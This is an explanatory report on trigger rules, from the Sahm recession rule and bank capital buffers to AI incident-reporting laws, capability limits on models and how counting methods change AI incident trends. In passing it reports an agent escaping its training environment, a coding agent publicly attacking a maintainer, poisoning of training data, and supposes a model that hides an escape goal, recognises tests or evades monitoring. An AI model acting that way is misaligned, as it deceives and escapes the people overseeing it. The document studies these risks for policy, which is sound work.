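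By her account, the rule would have quickly identified every recession of the previous 50 years without one false signal. But there were only seven, and she designed the rule knowing when they had happened. The years since 2019 are a better test. In May 2020, the unemployment figures for April took the indicator far above 0.5, a month before the committee that dates US recessions announced one. In August 2024, the rule gave what looks like a false alarm:

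| | First month | Second month | Third month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 (the low) | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.60% |
| May–July 2024 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.13% |
| Rise | | | | 0.53 points |

Two years later, the committee still had not dated a recession to 2024. Sahm herself had warned at the time that the signal might be wrong, because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. Unemployment was rising without the mass layoffs of a normal recession, and the formula can't distinguish a rise caused by layoffs from one caused by more people looking for work.

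If Congress had adopted her proposal, the government would have sent households about $200 billion that year. They would have benefited from it, but it would have added to the national debt and perhaps to inflation, which was still above the Federal Reserve's target.

### Bank buffers and the credit gap

The Sahm rule reacts to a downturn that has already begun. Bank regulators also have a trigger that reacts to a build-up of risk, ideally years before anything goes wrong. Under the international standards known as Basel III, they can make banks hold extra capital, called a countercyclical buffer, when lending has grown unusually fast. They start from the credit-to-GDP gap:

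*Gap = credit to households and companies as a % of GDP − the long-run trend of that ratio*

If the gap is 2 points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more). In between:

*Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8*

Suppose credit is 160% of GDP and the estimated trend is 153%. The gap is 7 points and the buffer is about 1.6%, or €1.6 billion for a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Three years later, economists re-estimate the trend with newer data and find that it was 157%. The gap was only 3 points, so the bank needed a buffer of about €300 million.

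Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as big as the gap itself. Most of the change came from re-estimating the trend, not from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. A trend is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, where regulators always have to estimate it.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements have replied that the gap, as calculated at the time, only needs to predict crises, and that it has done this better than most alternatives. This is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to explain to banks why they raised capital for a boom that no longer appears in the data. Perhaps partly for this reason, regulators treat the formula as a guide and often depart from it. The Federal Reserve, for example, still had its buffer at zero in 2025.

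### How sure to be before acting

Any trigger will sometimes act when nothing is wrong and sometimes fail to act when something is. How much evidence it should require depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that the event is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss:

*Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F*

*Expected cost of not acting = p × M*

Acting is cheaper when *p × M* is greater than *(1 − p) × F*, which rearranges to:

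*Act if p > F ÷ (F + M)*

*M* should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If the damage is already done, suspending a system won't undo it.

Suppose a bank suspects that fraudsters have learned to manipulate the AI agent that approves its loans. It has three options, with invented costs:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
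| Notify the regulator | €10,000 | €990,000 | 1% |
| Pause the agent for a day while engineers investigate | €500,000 | €4.5 million | 10% |
| Suspend the agent until further notice | €20 million | €30 million | 40% |

If the bank thinks there is a 15% chance that the fraud is real, it should notify the regulator and pause the agent for a day, but not suspend it indefinitely. Suspending it indefinitely would have an expected cost of €17 million, compared with €4.5 million for not suspending it. If the engineers find evidence that raises the probability to 60%, the expected cost falls to €8 million for suspending the agent and rises to €18 million for not suspending it, so the bank should suspend it.

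One definition of an incident therefore can't serve every purpose. Suspicion can be enough to trigger a law that requires only a short notice, but taking a product off the market requires better evidence. The one-day pause also shows that weak evidence can justify a step that causes little disruption and can be reversed.

The formula is less useful for catastrophes. If a false alarm costs €1 billion and a miss costs €1 trillion, the threshold is about 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop taking the next alarm seriously, an effect that is easy to leave out of the calculation.

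### What AI laws require after an incident

Most rules triggered by an AI incident so far require only a report. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone died, the provider must report once it suspects that its system was the cause. It can file an incomplete report and add to it later. Because reporting is a small burden, the formula above supports a low standard of proof.

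| Rule | Who reports | Deadline after becoming aware | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models who have signed it | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | The underlying duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026 |
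| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer may therefore soon have to report the same event to both states, with very different deadlines. The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

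Little public evidence exists yet on how these duties work. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025, but few companies will probably file under that article for now because of the postponement. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the state's reports and must produce an anonymised annual summary from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't compare the number of reports with the number of incidents in public databases.

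### A test on ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules like these would detect the incidents that matter. They designed a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI law and on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. From 27 candidate criteria they kept eight, which an assessor works through in order:

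1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it.
2. Does existing law exclude this area, as it often does for military uses? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the assessor escalates immediately, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
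4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

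Each incident receives one of three labels. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each one, they asked which step would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

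| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexual deepfakes of real people | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbots were linked to psychological harm, including hospital stays and deaths | Escalate |
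| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
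| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for the espionage case, which had a clear start, serious effects and an obvious role for AI. There were weaker grounds for escalating the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues escalated them because of their combined severity, but neither reached level 4 in any category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. An assessor who followed those descriptions strictly would have issued at most an alert for each, leaving three escalations instead of five.

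The ricin case shows the danger of asking about cause first. If investigators later found that a chatbot had helped with the poison, the case would move from "discard" to immediate escalation. When the possible harm is so great, even a 10% chance that AI was involved would justify a low-effort alert, so the criteria should include a category for cases that are still open.

The same team designed and applied the criteria, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have reached different results. It also chose incidents that were already prominent. Testing how often the criteria lead to needless escalation would also require a sample of ordinary incidents, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund.

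### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found four design patterns that would cause regulators to miss incidents.

Most of the triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model's weights but can't see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53, the theft alone isn't a critical safety incident, and by the time someone is hurt it may be too late to act. (Gomez and colleagues quote the SB 53 clause as also covering property damage, but the enacted law mentions only death and bodily injury.) Gomez and colleagues contrast the harm requirement with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox. They would require early reports when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single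 party can see both the risk and the resulting harm. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights comes close to this.

Both laws also assess incidents one at a time, with no rule for adding up small incidents that have the same cause. EU law already requires banks to add up such incidents.

Other triggers are hard to apply under time pressure. The AI Act covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer reading a log can't easily tell whether one has occurred. SB 53's catastrophe thresholds are easy to check, but so high that a cyberattack causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them. The researchers prefer the rules for banks, which use several moderate thresholds that a firm can measure. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes for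 vague legal terms before an incident happens.

The fourth pattern is applying rules written for single events to ongoing conditions, such as psychological harm from chatbots. Such harm is continuous and always crosses borders, so a rule would be triggered either constantly or never, depending on whether it covers such harm.

### Setting a tolerance

For standing conditions, the researchers suggest a method from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, so it sets a tolerance and acts when losses exceed it. An AI regulator could do the same with the share of conversations that show signs of a mental health crisis. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and measure it continuously before setting the limits. OpenAI and Anthropic publish occasional studies that use different categories, so nobody can combine their figures.

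A rule that uses a recent average as its baseline can miss a steady rise. Suppose a company flags 400 of every million conversations and promises to act if the rate rises 10% above its average for the previous 12 weeks. If the rate grows by 1% a week, the average grows too, so the rate is never more than about 6.6% above it and the company never acts. After a year the rate has reached about 670 per million, an increase of 68%.

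The Sahm rule avoids this problem by comparing unemployment with its recent low. If the company compared each week with the lowest week of the past year, it would act after ten weeks. But the lowest week may be low partly by chance, which would lead to more false alarms. Averaging several weeks, as the Sahm rule does with months, would reduce these. A fixed ceiling would also help, because a rate can rise slowly enough to avoid triggering any rule based on recent change.

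### When the company decides

Unemployment figures come from government statisticians, who have no special stake in whether the payments start, whereas reports of AI incidents come mostly from the company that may be at fault. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most hazards before anyone else but have the least reason to report them.

In the example of the bank with the loan agent, a missed fraud costs €30 million in total. Suppose the bank loses only €5 million of that and customers lose the rest. The bank's own threshold for suspending the agent is then 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%, instead of 40%. If the chance of fraud is 60%, the bank will keep the agent running even though suspending it would be better overall, and it can do this without lying.

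Legal definitions allow the same bias. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether a model's deception was dangerous enough to report. A reporting period that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives it an incentive to investigate slowly. Regulators could reduce this incentive by starting the period at an event with a clear record, such as the first internal alert or customer complaint.

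Outside observers would help too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices and report incidents. This would be a real improvement if the evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval and Anthropic can't easily end the arrangement. But some incidents leave no trace at any developer. Gomez and Machado note that some state influence campaigns were detected only by intelligence agencies and journalists.

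A trigger can fail even when incidents are reported honestly, because someone can withdraw it. It is least popular when it requires a burdensome action. In March 2016, the Bank of England announced that banks would need a 0.5% countercyclical buffer from the following year. It cancelled the increase in July, after Britain voted to leave the European Union and the economic outlook worsened. This was probably sensible, since the buffer is meant to be relaxed in bad times, but a regulator that had given in to the banks could have offered the same explanation.

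Voluntary promises are even weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models because an agent had broken out of its training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company deserves credit for pausing, but the choice was its own and it could choose differently next time.

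A trigger written into law changes the default. Payments now require a vote of Congress, but under Sahm's proposal they would go out unless Congress voted to stop them. An AI law could similarly require a company to suspend a system unless an independent body agreed that it was safe to continue.

### Limits on capability

All of these triggers apply only after something has happened. The alternative is to act when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, even if nothing has gone wrong. A capability trigger is closer to the credit gap than to the Sahm rule, since it measures the build-up of risk.

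Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits of this kind in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

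Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, it learns from a huge body of text to predict each next word or part of a word. In the usual form:

*Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)*

*Perplexity = e^loss*

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower scores. Altman and Brockman didn't propose a number for the first limit. Constantin points out that they also didn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

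Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His most concrete objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), using OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

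| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't capture progress outside this first stage of training, and he proposed using other measurements alongside it.

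Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse, such as by changing how it ends the first stage of training. This would cost almost nothing because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on capability tests, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this concern and note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing AI development.

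Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He cites Anthropic's own tests of four recent models, in which those with stronger initial training behaved better. Scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). This is weak evidence because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested, as Kaplan partly concedes. A stronger initial model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor.

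His alternative is to combine several measures: loss as an early warning, capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does. This combination would be harder to manipulate, but it would also give companies more room to dispute whether a model had reached the limit. Kaplan and Altman both speak for companies that such limits would restrict, which is a good reason for someone else to set them.

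American law already has a crude capability threshold, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some among the world's most capable. If regulators calculate the total the same way, a developer might not have to report a serious incident involving one of these models. Better training methods made this threshold outdated within about a year of SB 53 becoming law, much faster than inflation erodes the $1 billion threshold. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵.

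### Whether a warning will come in time

The main argument for capability limits is that the first serious AI incident might also be the worst. A rule triggered by an incident would then take effect too late.

If AI harm followed a stable pattern, society would almost certainly see a smaller disaster before one above $100 billion. Under the formula for heavy-tailed harm, the chance that an event above $1 billion also exceeds $100 billion is 100^(−a), where *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. That chance is 1% if *a* is 1, and 0.01% if *a* is 2.

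But AI changes between one incident and the next. A new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so a record of minor incidents with older models may be a poor guide to it. A model with the goal of escaping human control would also have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. And the most capable models may not be in public use, in which case customers couldn't report problems with them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best one it had released.

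A warning can also come too late to be useful. Suppose the time between a warning and a catastrophe is exponentially distributed, with an average of six months. A government that needs nine months to respond has a 22% chance of finishing in time, compared with 85% if it has a rule ready and needs one month. Even people who expect plenty of warnings therefore have good reason to decide in advance what to do.

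Experience with banks also supports some caution. Bank shares usually fall before a panic, but the panic came first in about a fifth of the cases that Baron and colleagues could check. On the other hand, the agent that escaped at OpenAI in September was a warning, and the company acted on it. AI systems have failed visibly at every level of capability so far, and it would be surprising if these failures stopped completely just before a catastrophe. It is less certain that anyone would recognise them as warnings.

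Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research. Evaluators could test the model in the meantime. The trigger is the end of training, which the company can't fail to notice and which happens whether or not the model has caused harm.

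## How definitions change the measured trend

Before tightening or relaxing a trigger, legislators will want to know whether AI is causing more harm than it used to. A yearly count of incidents can change because the amount of harm has changed or because compilers have changed their methods. In the 1980s, economists began to argue about whether one of the best-known trends in their field came partly from better record-keeping.

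### Unemployment before and after the war

Most economists believed that the US economy had become much calmer after the Second World War. Unemployment figures seemed to confirm it, because the rate rose much further in a typical downturn between 1900 and 1930 than in one after 1948. (Everyone agrees that the 1930s were far worse than either period, so the comparison leaves them out.)

But the two sets of figures come from different kinds of evidence. The government has surveyed households regularly since 1940. For earlier years, the economist Stanley Lebergott had a census only once a decade and had to estimate the years in between. Christina Romer (1986), in *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data*, found two features of his method that exaggerate the swings:

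- He assumed that the share of people in the labour force changed smoothly between censuses. In reality, some people stop looking for work in a recession and no longer count as unemployed.
- For construction, manufacturing and trade, he mostly assumed that employment rose and fell in proportion to output. If factory output fell 10% below its trend, his method also cut factory jobs by 10%, even if employers had kept most of those workers.

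Nobody could go back and survey households in 1910, so Romer made the modern data less accurate instead. She applied Lebergott's method to the years after 1948, as if she had only one good count per decade. She did this five times, starting the decades in different years, in case one set of years was unusual.

| Unemployment series | Average rise in a downturn | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
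| 1900–1930, Lebergott's estimates | 4.16 points | 2.38 |
| 1948–1982, household survey | 2.65 points | 1.58 |
| After 1948, by Lebergott's method (five versions) | 4.30–4.82 points | 1.90–2.48 |

Modern downturns look as severe as the early ones when measured the old way. For 1975, the old method gives an unemployment rate between 9.8% and 11.5%, whereas the survey rate was 8.5%. Even with the old method, year-to-year changes were about a quarter smaller after the war, compared with more than half smaller in the survey data.

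Romer then estimated how much the old method exaggerates and corrected the early figures accordingly. The correction lowered the unemployment rate for 1894 from 18.4% to 12.3%, and for 1921 from 11.7% to 8.7%. It is less certain than the comparison because it assumes that employers and workers behaved similarly in both periods. Romer found some support for this assumption in factory data from the 1920s and 1930s, but almost no evidence for construction or trade, and she describes the new figures as very rough.

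Other economists soon replied. David Weir examined the figures sector by sector and concluded that even an extreme correction couldn't make the early twentieth century as stable as the postwar decades. Balke and Gordon (1986), in *The Estimation of Prewar GNP Volatility, 1869-1938*, cite his work and reach a similar conclusion about national output, for which Romer had made the same kind of argument. They compared the size of swings around the trend before and after the war, so a ratio of 1 means that nothing changed:

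| Measure of output | Swings before the war, relative to 1950–1980 |
|---|---|
| Standard estimates | About 2 |
| Romer's estimates, 1872–1914 | 1.17 |
| Romer's estimates, 1872–1928 | 1.35 |
| Balke and Gordon's estimates | 1.43–2.16 |
| Railway freight | About 1.3 |

Changing only the years covered raises Romer's ratio from 1.17 to 1.35, because the longer period includes the First World War and the slump of 1920–21. Balke and Gordon argue for including those years, since the postwar period contains the Korean War. Their estimates are higher mainly because they used the Commerce Department's figures for national output after 1908, which differ substantially from Romer's for 1915–23. They also added data on railways and construction, whereas Romer inferred the output of the whole economy from the output of goods.

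Railway freight figures are a useful check because they run from before 1869 to the present and need no reconstruction. If anything, they understate the fall in volatility, because lorries later took over much of the trade in finished goods and left the railways with raw materials, whose production may swing more. The economy probably became less volatile, but by less than the standard figures showed.

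### Dating old recessions by the modern rule

The official list of US recessions may also mix two definitions. In *Remeasuring Business Cycles* (1994), Romer found that the National Bureau of Economic Research seems to have dated early recessions from detrended data, which has long-run growth removed. For the years after 1927, it used the actual level of activity.

The difference matters because output can grow more slowly than its trend without falling. Here is an invented economy with a trend of 3% a year:

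| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 5% | 2% | −2% | 1% | 4% |
| Growth relative to trend | 2 points | −1 point | −5 points | −2 points | 1 point |

Output falls only in Year 3, so the modern rule gives a one-year recession. The old rule uses detrended output, which falls in Years 2, 3 and 4, so it gives a three-year recession. Anyone who used the old rule for the nineteenth century and the modern one for the twentieth would conclude that recessions had become much shorter.

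Romer wrote a simple rule that closely reproduces the postwar dates and applied it to 1884–1940. This moved peaks later and troughs earlier, which made the recessions of that period shorter. By these dates, recessions were no shorter or milder after the Second World War than before the First, but expansions were longer. Longer expansions mean fewer recessions, so this part of the postwar improvement seems to be real.

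*An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles Since the 1790's* (Davis 2005) redates the cycles of 1796–1914 using a single index of industrial production. The official dates imply that the economy spent nearly every other year in recession. The new dating changes more than 40% of the peaks and troughs and removes the cycles that researchers had doubted most.

### Whether financial crises have become more common

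A trend also depends on which countries a list covers. In 2001, Michael Bordo, Barry Eichengreen and colleagues asked whether banking and currency crises had become more frequent over 120 years. In 21 countries, the chance that a country had a crisis in a given year was about 5% before 1914, 13% between the wars, 7% from 1945 to 1971 and 10% from 1973 to 1997. Adding 35 more countries raised the figure for the last period to 12%.

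Crises had become more common since the 1950s and 1960s by either measure, but adding countries increased the measured rise from about 40% to about 70%. A comparison starting in 1919 would have shown a fall in frequency. Bordo and colleagues found little evidence that crises had become longer or more costly.

Baron and Dieckelmann reassessed how often banking crises occur and how severe they are, using a chronology Baron built with Verner and Xiong. Compared with the older lists combined, this chronology drops 53 crises, most of them mild, and adds 27, most of them severe, so banking crises look rarer and more severe. If most of the dropped crises came from one period, the revision would also change the trend.

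### AI incidents by year and month

The most widely quoted trend in AI incidents comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that takes its yearly incident totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID).

| Year | Incidents in the AIID | Changes that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | Under 100 a year | The database opened in November 2020, so editors added most of these years in hindsight |
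| 2022 | About 100 | The database's founders proposed recording repeats as "variants" of an existing incident, which lowers the count |
| 2023 | About 149 | None known |
| 2024 | 233 | None known |
| 2025 | 362 | None known |
| 2026 | No full-year figure yet; editors added 148 between May and July | An editor searched the local press in Kosovo; since October, a campaign and an event within it can both count |

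(The figure for 2023 follows from a 56.4% rise in 2024, which the security firm RockCyber quotes from the previous *AI Index*. The one for 2022 follows from growth of about 50% a year up to 2024, as Booth (2026) reported in *TIME*.)

The count has grown by roughly half every year since 2022, doubling about every 19 months. Our World in Data (2026) publishes the same series, so its chart is not independent evidence of this growth.

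Late entries can distort comparisons between years, but the comparison between 2024 and 2025 may avoid this problem. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition lists the same total for 2024 (233) as the 2025 edition did, so the 2024 and 2025 totals were probably each counted soon after the year ended.

The OECD's monitor (AIM) provides monthly figures. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the average at about 330 a month during 2025. Stanford HAI found a record 435 incidents in January 2026, but an average of only 326 for the six months up to then. January was unusual, and news coverage of the Grok deepfakes that month may explain some of the increase.

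The OECD's running totals allow a rough estimate for later months. The totals rose by 630 entries between 10 November and 2 December 2026, but these include hazards as well as incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor around mid-2026. If incidents still make up 63% of entries, the monitor is now adding about 540 incidents a month.

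The monitor's method can affect this trend even when the definition stays the same. It groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so an article about a lawsuit that appears a month after the first reports may count as a new incident. As more AI cases reach court, the number of incidents recorded per case will probably grow. The monitor also uses a language model to identify incidents, so replacing that model with a newer one could suddenly raise or lower the count.

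### Three ways for a count to rise

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents mixes how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. As a formula:

*Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a database records the harm*

Growth in the three factors multiplies. Analysts often use logarithms instead, because these simply add up:

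| Invented example | Change | Multiply by | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Doubles | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Harm per unit of exposure | Falls by 20% | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Chance of a record | Rises by half | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Recorded incidents | Rise by 140% | 2.4 | 0.88 |

In this example, AI has become safer to use, yet the number of incidents has more than doubled. Most of the growth comes from wider use, and most of the rest from better reporting.

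Changes in definition usually affect the last factor, the average number of records per harmful event. If editors stop merging similar events, they create more records from the same harm. Duplicates can push this factor above one.

The AIID's total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If exposure grew by 50% and the chance that an incident was recorded stayed the same, harm per use rose by about 4%. If that chance also grew by 20%, harm per use fell by 14%. Both assumptions are plausible, so the count alone can't show whether AI became more or less dangerous to use.

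### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for one kind of harm. They started with a question that specified who was at risk, what exposed them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The question was how many conversations a year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them, and they compared 2024 with 2025.

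In a search of incident databases for a minimum figure, matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77. But many were duplicates, and others were general articles about the danger of chatbots. With these removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AIID had two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Two of the twelve cover large numbers of people or chatbot personas, and one of these is based on OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts. Together, the twelve entries represent an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases of harm, up from two in 2024. This total mainly reflects OpenAI's decision to publish a figure.

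No complete record of such conversations exists, so the researchers combined partial sources:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the US. This gave 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot and every week.
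3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that 60% of responses to such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD matches before cleaning | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| OECD individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
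| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to a little over half its earlier level. (Mengesha and colleagues give the ratio as 0.55, which is about right, but they print the division upside down, as 3 ÷ 1.7.)

In the formula, the raw OECD count rose 9.6-fold because exposure tripled and records per harmful conversation rose about 5.8-fold, while harm per conversation fell to 0.56 times its earlier level. With the cleaned cases, records per harmful conversation rose only 1.8-fold, and one or two more cases would change that figure greatly. This factor also reflects more than reporting, since the press covers deaths and lawsuits rather than bad answers in private conversations.

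### How certain the improvement is

The researchers classify each trend by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. When exposure is rising, a harm is "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, a harm is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "receding" if it is also falling. They label a trend "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak.

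For the chatbot case, they assumed that the true amount of harm in each year was probably between half and twice their estimate, and that exposure could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. A simulation then gave these weights:

- mitigating, 58.6%
- unclassifiable, 31.6%
- escalating, 9.8%.

The first figure isn't quite the probability that chatbots became safer. Under the same assumptions, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of cases and rose in about 14%. The researchers then move some of the weight to "unclassifiable" to reflect the conflict between the two. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.7.

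The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but they aren't. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so any error in the number of users changes both figures by the same proportion and cancels out of their ratio. The estimate of 243 million weekly users likely contains such an error. That would be about seven in ten Americans, and the estimate probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots.

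The same is true of the 0.15% share of users who talked about self-harm. A survey found that twice as many US adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If the self-harm share also doubled, exposure rose sixfold and harm 3.3 times, but the ratio of harm to exposure stays at 0.56.

The ratio depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. These used especially difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. This wouldn't affect the trend if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years. A more serious weakness is the assumption that every chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. If other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still gave bad responses 60% of the time, the overall share of bad responses would be 42% and the ratio would be 0.70, a smaller improvement.

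The rise in total harm is less certain. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, so the total rose only if exposure grew by a factor of more than 1.8. If exposure doubled, harmful conversations increased by about 11%, well within the margin of error.

Yearly totals also hide a reversal during 2025. By the researchers' figures, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, the weekly number reached roughly 150,000 in July. By December, after OpenAI had changed its models, it was back to about 29,000. Comparing whole years therefore shows a large rise in harm, while comparing January 2024 with December 2025 shows a slight fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike within a period.

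They had better data on self-driving cars, because US companies must report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the weight on "mitigating" was 91%. They declined to give a trend for cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, or investment scams with deepfakes. Attackers don't announce failed attempts, and nobody has a full count of police face-recognition searches.

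### How to check a trend

Suppose a database had 100 incidents in Year 1 and 180 in Year 2, but its editors began accepting near misses at the start of Year 2. To check the trend, a researcher can apply different rules to the same records:

| Rule, applied to both years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the published totals) | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Old definition, without near misses | 100 | 130 | +30% |
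| New definition, with near misses | 140 | 180 | +29% |
| Injury or death only | 40 | 38 | −5% |
| Death only | 5 | 8 | +60% |

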